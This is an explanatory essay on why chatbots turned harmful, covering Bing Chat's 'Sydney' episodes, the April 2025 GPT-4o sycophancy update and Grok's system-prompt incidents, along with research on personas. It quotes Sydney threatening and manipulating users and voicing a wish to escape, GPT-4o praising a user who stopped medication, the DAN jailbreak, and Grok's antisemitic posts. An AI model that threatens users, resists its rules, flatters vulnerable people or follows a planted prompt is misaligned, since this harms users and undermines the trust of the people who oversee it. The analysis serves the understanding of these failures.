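The complaint from India is early evidence in a case that people have used to support almost every explanation of harmful chatbots. Bing Chat ran on a stronger model than ChatGPT and may have lacked some of ChatGPT's training. Its users wanted a kind of conversation that Microsoft had not planned for, and OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft to wait. New facts about the case came out as late as May 2026.

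### From India to the front page

Microsoft had been testing its search chatbot, codenamed Sydney, long before most people heard of it. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that it had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia. The first version used an older Microsoft model called Turing-Megatron. The team gradually changed it until it ran on what Parakhin called the best model OpenAI had produced.

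On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot. Mollman recounts that the bot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the bot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless."

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group on 7 February 2023. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) described its effort to make its AI "responsible by design" and promised to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. The company would not name the OpenAI model behind the chatbot but said it was more advanced than ChatGPT's GPT-3.5, according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*.

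Things went wrong almost at once. On 15 February, Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that the chatbot might be "one of the most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far. After learning that a user, Marvin von Hagen, had published its confidential rules on Twitter, the chatbot told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Mowshowitz, who collected such cases in *AI #1*, thought this one arguably started the affair. When another user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and said, "You have not been a good user."

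On 14 February Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* talked to the chatbot for two hours. It told him that it loved him, that he was not happily married and that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine. Roose published his account two days later. Mollman (2023) reported that the conversation left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

By then Microsoft had published a review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, in which it blamed very long chats. On 17 February, in a second post with the same title, it announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Bing also began to politely decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

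Gupta's complaint went largely unnoticed until 20 February, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, drew attention to it. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India. GeekWire reported that on 14 March, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing's users had been talking to an early version of the model for five weeks.

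### The larger model

A month before Microsoft named the model behind Bing Chat, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the model's greater capability might explain the failures. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, he wrote that he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, since many of the failures looked new or worse than ChatGPT's. He did not know why, but he raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat used a larger model and that "agentic" failures, in which a chatbot seems to pursue its own goals, are harder to remove from larger models. He cited the tests by Perez and colleagues, which he had helped to write.

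Hubinger was right that the model was new and more powerful. It is harder to establish the other half of his hypothesis, that its power made the hostility difficult to train away.

Fortune (2023) asked why Microsoft had not used a smaller, better-behaved system. It cited OpenAI's finding that people often preferred the answers of smaller models trained on better data, even when larger models did better on standard tests. But OpenAI's comparison varied the training as well as the size, and people preferred the smaller models because of their training. The finding is therefore at least as good an argument that Bing Chat lacked training as that Microsoft should have used a smaller model.

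The test results from Perez and colleagues also fit Bing Chat imperfectly. Larger models more often expressed a wish to preserve themselves, which resembles Bing's anger at people who published its rules. But larger models also agreed with the user more often, while Bing Chat was notorious for disagreeing. One reader of Hubinger's post called this lack of sycophancy one of Bing's most striking characteristics. Branwen replied that Bing was polite enough until somebody started an argument. That is probably true, but it means that Bing's behaviour depended on the conversation and not only on the size of the model.

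Nathan Labenz, who tested an early GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, found that it would do anything he asked, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack, without objecting. That is dangerous, but very different from arguing with a user about the date, as Bing Chat did. So two early versions of roughly the same model failed in nearly opposite ways, and their shared level of ability does not easily explain the difference.

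The trials in India could in principle settle the matter. If Gupta was talking to Turing-Megatron, the hostility predated the stronger model, so a leap in ability can't have caused it. For more than a year, Microsoft's statements suggested that this was the case. In February 2023 a spokeswoman said that the Indian tests had used "earlier models". In June 2024 a spokesman, Frank Shaw, told Roose (2024) that the tests had not involved GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

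After Roose's article appeared, Shaw took this back. Microsoft had looked further and found that Bing did run "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Gupta could have been in that trial or using the older system. Shaw's correction leaves the capability explanation possible but gives it little support.

### The missing training

In a long reply to Hubinger, Branwen guessed that Bing Chat had never been trained with RLHF. He based this on how the bot wrote, the time available and what Microsoft said about its methods.

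Bing Chat fell into repetitive loops, as base models do. RLHF tends to remove such loops because human raters dislike them. Bing Chat would also try to write poems without rhymes, which ChatGPT generally refused to do. Branwen found it most telling that Bing Chat's mistakes grew worse as a conversation went on, whereas ChatGPT tended to "snap out of it".

He attributed this last difference to the kind of fine-tuning. A model trained only to imitate good conversations gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the examples contain few mistakes. Once it writes something odd, the conversation no longer looks like the examples, and the most likely continuation may be something odder. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, including bad ones, so the model gets some practice at recovering from them.

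A simple calculation shows how much this could matter in a long chat. Suppose a model has a small chance *ε* of going wrong at each turn. If it recovers by the next turn, a chat of *T* turns contains about *εT* bad replies on average. If it never recovers, every later reply is bad too, and for small *ε* the average is about

$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

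If *ε* is set at one in a thousand for illustration, lengthening a chat from 5 turns to 50 multiplies the expected number of bad replies by ten if the model recovers, and by more than 80 if it doesn't. Microsoft's limit of five turns makes good sense if the model doesn't recover. Branwen called the limit "a crude hack", since it hides the weakness without fixing it.

Branwen's argument about time is weaker. He thought ChatGPT's success had made Bing's chatbot an urgent project, leaving Microsoft less than two and a half months before the launch, too little to build an RLHF system from scratch. But Satya Nadella had seen the new model in the summer of 2022. Branwen acknowledged this and said Microsoft might have had closer to six months to prepare, which he still considered short.

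His best evidence was a talk by Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for such models at Microsoft. Bird described a "conversation simulator" that produced thousands of harmful conversations. Her team labelled them, used them to improve filters that recognise harmful text, and repeated the process until launch. She did not mention RLHF or reinforcement learning. Such a filter can block an obvious threat of violence, but it is less likely to catch a chatbot that has been declaring its love for an hour, because no single message is clearly forbidden.

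An omission from a talk is weak evidence. Branwen also relied on a tweet of 1 March 2023 in which Parakhin mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" while describing an update. Branwen took this to mean that the earlier versions had not had RLHF, but Parakhin may have been listing the several models that Bing used.

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a version of GPT-4 without further training. Branwen regarded this as further proof and has added a note to his original comment saying that his theory "has now been confirmed", though only parts of it have been.

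| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4 | Microsoft confirmed it in March 2023 |
| Some users in India got results from that model in 2022 | Microsoft confirmed it in June 2024 |
| The model had less training than the GPT-4 that OpenAI later released | Unnamed people told the *Wall Street Journal*, and the dates fit |
| It had no RLHF at launch | Branwen inferred it from the bot's behaviour and Microsoft's remarks |
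| OpenAI withheld the data that RLHF needs | Branwen inferred it from the companies' rivalry |

OpenAI finished the basic training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months refining it before the release in March 2023. A copy that Microsoft was already adapting during that time could have missed most of the refinement, or it could have had some RLHF and needed more. Bing Chat probably had less of the training that makes a chatbot behave well, but the claim that it had none is still only a good guess.

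Branwen was less certain at the time than his note suggests. After an anonymous source told him that the model was not GPT-4, he wrote that it was probably best to assume it was a heavily retrained GPT-3, and that the answer mattered little. That was true for his purposes, because a model of either size could misbehave if it had learned to imitate conversations without learning to recover from bad ones.

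### An unexpected kind of conversation

Microsoft's first-week review gives a milder account. The company reported that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs up, and that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", a use it "didn't fully envision". In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone.

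Both causes are plausible, and Roose's conversation fits them well. He talked to the chatbot for two hours and asked about its hidden desires, which is not a typical search query. Microsoft added that the behaviour took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it.

The explanation works less well for the user who only wanted to see a film. The user was not hostile when Bing began to insist that it was 2022. Bing may have matched the user's growing irritation as they argued, but the quarrel began with its own error about the date. Gupta's comparison with another robot was also only a mild provocation, yet Bing replied about being alone and powerless.

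Microsoft's published figures don't show how much the length of a conversation affected Bing Chat's behaviour. The company reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and that most people found what they wanted within five turns. To tell whether long conversations confused the chatbot or just gave it more chances to misbehave, one would need to know how often the fifth reply went wrong compared with the fiftieth. A chatbot with the same small chance of misbehaving at every turn would still misbehave mostly in long sessions, because those have more turns.

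Microsoft's surprise is also odd, because its Xiaoice chatbot had millions of users in China who talked to it for companionship. The team seems to have thought of Bing as a search engine with a chat window, and tested it accordingly. Parakhin wrote that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI issues. Misjudging how people would use Bing is therefore a much better explanation for Microsoft missing the behaviour than for the model behaving that way.

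### The warnings

The *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly in adding its technology to Bing. OpenAI reportedly said that it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Microsoft went ahead, and Digital Trends published an article titled *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

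Parakhin said that "this angle of attack was a genuine surprise" and that the chatbot had run abroad for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A warning about bizarre responses describes a general type of failure, and the particular form it took may still have surprised Parakhin. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. People close to OpenAI, which was both Microsoft's partner and its competitor, benefited from the suggestion that Microsoft had spoiled a good model. Parakhin was publicly defending his own product while it was in trouble.

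But his claim of zero complaints was wrong, because Gupta's complaint was on Microsoft's own forum. He may not have known about it at launch, since the representative who answered it apparently didn't understand it. If so, Microsoft had run a trial to find problems without a reliable way to get reports of them to the people in charge of the product.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Roose a more damaging account in 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" meant to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft began its Indian test without the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

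If that is right, people at both companies had seen the behaviour before February 2023. But Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft confirmed only part of his account in its correction. Shaw said that the company had used an early GPT-4 in India and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but he did not mention reports of strange behaviour in the statement Roose quoted.

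Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since supported the claim about the missing review. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, told a federal court in Oakland in May 2026 that Microsoft deployed the model in India before the board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she said the company should "set strong precedents" for more powerful ones. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) adds that the Indian deployment was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board of directors to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

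Skipping the review broke the companies' own procedure. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 to examine powerful models before their first release or use in a product. It cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through review.

It is less clear that a timely review would have prevented anything. Shaw said that reviewers later approved the Indian tests and had also approved the version released in early 2023. Their job was to look for major risks, which they may have taken to mean help with weapons or crime rather than sullen replies to users.

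Microsoft probably had a general warning and at least one specific complaint before the launch, but the evidence does not show that the people who chose the launch date had read Gupta's post or expected anything like Roose's conversation.

### A change of character

None of these explanations makes clear why a program that had been answering questions about films turned spiteful within a few minutes. The persona account is an attempt to explain that switch.

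A base model's training text comes from polite librarians, jealous lovers and people writing stories about murderous computers. To continue a passage well, the model has to infer what kind of person is speaking. Fine-tuning makes one character, the helpful assistant, by far the most likely speaker, but the model can still write the others. If a conversation begins to read like a scene with a hostile machine, the most likely next line may be a hostile one, and the model needs no new ability to write it.

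The idea can be put as a rule for updating odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{chat})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{chat})} = \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{chat}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{chat}\mid\text{helpful})}.$$

Suppose the odds that the character is hostile start at 1 to 1,000, and each tense exchange is twice as likely in a story with a hostile machine as in one with a helpful assistant. After five such exchanges, the chance that the character is hostile is about 3%. After ten it is about even, and after fifteen it is 97%. The numbers are invented, and a real network does not literally do this calculation, but the example shows how a steady series of tense exchanges can produce what looks like a sudden change of personality.

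A reader of Hubinger's post used the same idea to qualify his argument. Perez and colleagues had put their questions to a model playing an assistant character. The reader argued that their results therefore showed that larger models give that character a stronger wish to survive, not that larger models have such a wish whatever they are writing. Branwen answered that the distinction made no practical difference, because companies sell their models as assistants.

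He also noticed an effect peculiar to Bing, which could search the web. Within days, the web was full of articles about a deranged chatbot named Sydney. When a user asked Bing about Sydney, the search results could bring those descriptions into the conversation and lead the model to imitate them. Later models may have learned the character from their training data. By late 2024 people were reporting characters like Sydney in Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although it is hard to tell whether these came from training data or from users' prompting.

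#### The Waluigi effect

In March 2023 Cleo Nardo, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed a bolder version in *The Waluigi Effect*. Nardo claimed that training a chatbot to have a good quality makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The name comes from Nintendo's Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the good-natured Luigi.

Nardo gave several reasons. People usually write rules down where somebody is likely to break them, so a text full of rules suggests a rule-breaker. Describing a virtuous character in detail takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite then takes only a little more. Fiction also has many heroes who turn out to be villains.

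Nardo also conjectured that the change goes mostly one way. Polite behaviour never quite rules out a villain, who may be pretending, but a single threat rules out a truly polite character. If so, a chatbot that has turned nasty should tend to stay that way, and people had noticed that Bing seldom apologised and returned to normal.

The same arithmetic shows a gap in the argument that the villain must eventually emerge. If a hidden villain would show himself in one reply out of five, each polite reply multiplies the odds that there is one by 0.8. Ten polite replies in a row would reduce a 10% chance of a villain to about 1%. An ordinary conversation should therefore make the chatbot safer as it goes on. For a villain to become more likely, something else has to raise the odds, such as a user who keeps provoking the chatbot or an error that it refuses to admit.

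Stories also contain villains who reform, and a user or an operator can steer a conversation back. Sydney was needy and theatrical, and it told a journalist that it loved him. This looks more like an assistant character that training had never firmly established than the opposite of a helpful search assistant, which would presumably give useless answers.

#### Later research on personas

Nardo argued from examples. Researchers have since looked for characters inside the networks and found good evidence for the general idea.

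In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it was told to be evil with its activity when it was told not to be. The difference gave them a pattern of activity that they could strengthen or weaken. Strengthening it made the model write malicious answers without further training. They found similar patterns for sycophancy and for making things up. By measuring these patterns just before the model replied, they could partly predict how it would behave.

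*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly found a "toxic persona" feature in models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. In ordinary text, the feature responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters, which suggests that the models had drawn on a character they had learned before the fine-tuning.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, is the work closest to Roose's evening with Bing. They had three open models play 275 characters and mapped the models' internal activity for each. This activity varied mainly with how much the character resembled the usual assistant. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was programming, but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own nature. Models that had drifted were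 more likely to give harmful answers. When the researchers kept the activity within its normal range, harmful answers became much rarer and the models did about as well as before on tests of ability.

This supports the persona account on the point that matters most here, since the models' conduct changed while their abilities stayed much the same. It gives less support to the Waluigi effect, because models that left the assistant character drifted towards many others, including mystics and people with invented life stories, and not specifically towards its opposite. All three studies also used models newer than Bing Chat, and outsiders can't run the same measurements on the model that talked to Roose.

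### The comparison with ChatGPT

ChatGPT came from the same developer as the model inside Bing and reached the public at nearly the same time, but it did not become known for threatening people. In February 2023 the two differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause. ChatGPT used the weaker GPT-3.5, had been through RLHF, and could not search the web for what people were writing about it.

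A better test came on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users access to GPT-4. If the model's power had been enough to cause Bing's behaviour, ChatGPT should have started behaving the same way. It produced no comparable wave of threats and declarations of love. Hubinger had suggested only that such failures were harder to remove from a larger model, and ChatGPT's record after six months of refinement is compatible with that. But the comparison is evidence against the view that the jump to GPT-4 alone explains Sydney's behaviour.

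The missing-training explanation predicts the result correctly, because both versions of ChatGPT had the RLHF training that Bing Chat is thought to have lacked. It doesn't imply that a fully trained chatbot will be harmless. RLHF can suppress one unpleasant character and encourage another, as it did when the same general method produced the flattery of April 2025.

If long, personal conversations were enough to cause hostility, ChatGPT should have been worse than Bing, since it was built for chatting and at first had no five-turn limit. Long conversations did prove dangerous for some ChatGPT users years later, but in those cases the chatbot agreed with their delusions rather than turning hostile. Length seems to make a chatbot more likely to misbehave without determining how it does so.

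The ignored-warnings explanation is about companies, so it can be checked against OpenAI's conduct. It predicts that a developer taking the risk of bizarre answers seriously would have kept working on its own GPT-4 product, and OpenAI did so for five weeks after Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

The persona account implies that ChatGPT could also play a hostile character if somebody pushed it hard enough. Users soon showed this with a prompt called DAN ("do anything now"), which told ChatGPT to act as an AI without rules. They had to invent the prompt, share it and revise it as OpenAI responded, whereas Bing became hostile after just a question about cinema times and a disagreement over the year.

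## Can a chatbot turn harmful without becoming more capable?

Microsoft released a stronger model and a half-trained character together in Bing Chat, so that case cannot show whether a chatbot can turn harmful without becoming more capable. Two cases from 2025 come closer to a fair test. In April, OpenAI changed the rewards used to train ChatGPT's default model. In May and July, changes to Grok's instructions led it to post about "white genocide" and then to praise Hitler. Neither company had just made its model much more capable, and both products' behaviour changed within days or hours.

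### How users' ratings tipped ChatGPT

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. In April the company wanted to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI later judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model flatter users.

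Some arithmetic shows how harmless-looking changes can add up this way. Suppose the existing reward score puts a frank answer ahead of a flattering one by a margin *d*, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering one ahead by *g*. If the ratings make up a share *v* of the new total, the frank answer's lead is

$$(1-v)\,d - v\,g,$$

which turns negative once *v* exceeds *d*/(*d* + *g*). With *d* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, that happens at about 17%. An adjustment that gives users' approval a 10% share leaves the frank answer ahead, and so does a second one of the same size if somebody tests it alone. Together they give approval 20%, and training begins to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, and the tipping point would differ from prompt to prompt, so a real model would shift more gradually.

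A thumbs-up also records only how one person felt about one answer. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT answered, "I’m proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

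OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the Sunday change quickly removed much of the harm. If so, a new prompt made the same network noticeably less sycophantic overnight. The system prompt may also have contributed to the original fault. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

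### What each review showed

OpenAI's post-mortem describes the review of the update from the company's side. *The New York Times* published a fuller account that November, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, was the favourite in the A/B test.

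| Stage of review | What it showed | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Good results in general, including on behaviour | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | HH was among the best-scoring candidates | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Expert testers | The model "felt" slightly off | They had only an impression to set against favourable numbers |
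| A/B test | Users preferred HH and were likelier to return to it daily | Users often like flattery |

OpenAI had tests for some other kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and invented facts, but it mostly used them to track progress and did not let them block a launch. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. Suppose one version earns 60 points of approval for useful answers and 5 for flattery, while another earns 58 and 12. The second wins, 70 to 65, although it is less useful. Training a model on users' approval and then choosing between versions by approval selects for flattery twice, so adding more users to the test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong version.

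Only the expert testers were in a position to notice the problem. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' judgment.

Accounts differ on how clearly they objected. OpenAI says nobody explicitly named sycophancy. The *Times* reports a more definite objection from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team recalled telling colleagues that HH felt off, and the article describes the model as too eager to validate users and prolong the conversation. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

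Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. OpenAI's version was convenient for a company explaining a mistake, and the employees spoke months later, when it was known what had gone wrong. Slack messages are dated, so this is one of the few disagreements a court could settle by reading the record.

### Ignorance, a gap in measurement or a commercial choice?

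OpenAI did not know some important things. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that this was "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". The team investigating misuse looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

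OpenAI also admitted that the growing use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" had not been a primary focus of its work. Flattery can do far more harm to someone who has stopped taking medication than to someone with a business plan, who may lose money. A company that saw its product mainly as a work tool would have underestimated this danger even if it had noticed the flattery.

Some OpenAI staff had thought about the danger much earlier. In 2020 the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and users were falling in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued over whether to allow such uses, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told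 the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", and that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky.

In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But the finding should have made OpenAI wary of treating frequent return visits as a sign of success.

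The missing test is harder to excuse as ignorance. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, a move that Nick Turley, who later became head of the product, said was controversial among researchers. So when OpenAI had to weigh usage against flattery in April 2025, it could count how many people came back each day but had no measure of how much the chatbot flattered them.

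Jasmine Sun argued on jasmi.news in May 2025 that "the misalignment was between safety interests and product goals", and also between what users say they want and what they reward with a thumbs-up. She concluded that the problem did not lie in the model; OpenAI could make ChatGPT less obsequious, and eventually did. She was surprised that anybody else was surprised, because technology companies have long tuned products to hold people's attention.

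Sun is right about the incentive to please users, and it explains why good tests alone might not have prevented the release. But she goes too far in clearing the model. GPT-4o's behaviour matched the reward its developers had built but not their stated intentions, since it broke OpenAI's own published rule against sycophancy. This is an ordinary failure of alignment, which the pressure to please users helps explain.

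The Georgetown Law paper, written by four former US government technologists, also lists cuts to safety work at OpenAI before April. It cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing, and concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. The list makes it plausible that OpenAI rushed, but it doesn't connect any particular cut to HH. More time on the existing tests would not have helped much, because none of them measured flattery.

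After the scandal, OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to the *Times*, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses", which was true only in comparison with HH.

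OpenAI could blame a gap in measurement for its release of HH, but not for its decision to keep GG. By then the company knew about the fault and chose to accept a milder form of it while it worked on a better model.

### GPT-4o after the rollback

HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of the harm people associate with GPT-4o. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March.

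In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and the group Common Sense Media compared the two that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. From a sample of conversations after the change, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The estimate gives an idea of how many vulnerable people a default setting reaches, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

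Many users disliked the safer model, which they found cold. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth those users had asked for. Some of them disagreed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were trying to recreate GPT-4o themselves.

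The Keep4o campaign was still running eight months after GPT-4o's removal, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). On 7 October a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights as an archive, comparing the request to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last main versions there on 14 January 2027.

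OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but short-term feedback doesn't fully explain these users' attachment. People who campaign for a model eight months after losing it are reacting to more than a single pleasant answer, and by most measures of satisfaction they would be its greatest success. Some may have been right that GPT-4o was good for them. But a company that rewards lasting attachment could train another model that some people find very hard to leave.

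### Grok's instructions in February and May

The rewards in the ChatGPT case changed the network itself. xAI's explanations for Grok's first two scandals of 2025 involve only the system prompt.

In February users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who used to work at OpenAI had made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change.

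In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. No such genocide is taking place. xAI said in a statement, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the usual review.

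The same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not made clear whether the same modification was responsible.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The off-topic replies fit a crude instruction better than a gradual change in the model, since no user had asked for them and they had the same theme whatever the question. But xAI did not say who had changed the prompt, and *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* noted that the company did not say how. Grok produced a purported copy of the instruction, which told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent such a text as easily as it can invent a quotation.

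Sun thought that in this episode Grok was aligned with its owner but misaligned with its users. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same false claim, so her reading is natural, but nobody has shown that he ordered the change.

xAI promised three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler.

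### The July instructions

In the most notorious exchange, an account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in floods in Texas "future fascists". Grok drew attention to the surname with the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

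Two sets of instructions could have produced this. The first was public, and xAI added it over the weekend before the posts. xAI told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them well. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI made the change after Musk complained about Grok's answers, and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday 8 July, the day of the scandal.

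The second set, the outdated lines that xAI blamed on its update of 7 July, became public only in the company's apology. Besides the order to mirror the tone of other posts, the lines that Engadget quotes include instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said it had found the lines responsible through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which removal makes a problem disappear.

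An ablation is the right experiment for this question, but xAI ran it in private and its statement gave no figures. xAI's remedy in May had been to publish the prompt on GitHub. That let outsiders see the kind of change that had caused trouble in May, but not instructions that entered by another route, as they did in the next incident.

The timing fits xAI's account, since the public lines had been in place since the weekend and the worst posts came after the update. But Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times, said this was not new, and blamed the public changes made a few days earlier. If many of those uses came before the update, the old lines made an existing problem worse.

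xAI's emphasis on mirroring also leaves something out. The Steinberg account had posted something hateful about dead children, but Grok supplied the antisemitism. Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The line about offending the politically correct may explain these replies better than the one about tone. It also closely resembles the public instruction that xAI had written on purpose. Even if the company correctly identified the trigger, it had deliberately pushed Grok in the same direction days earlier.

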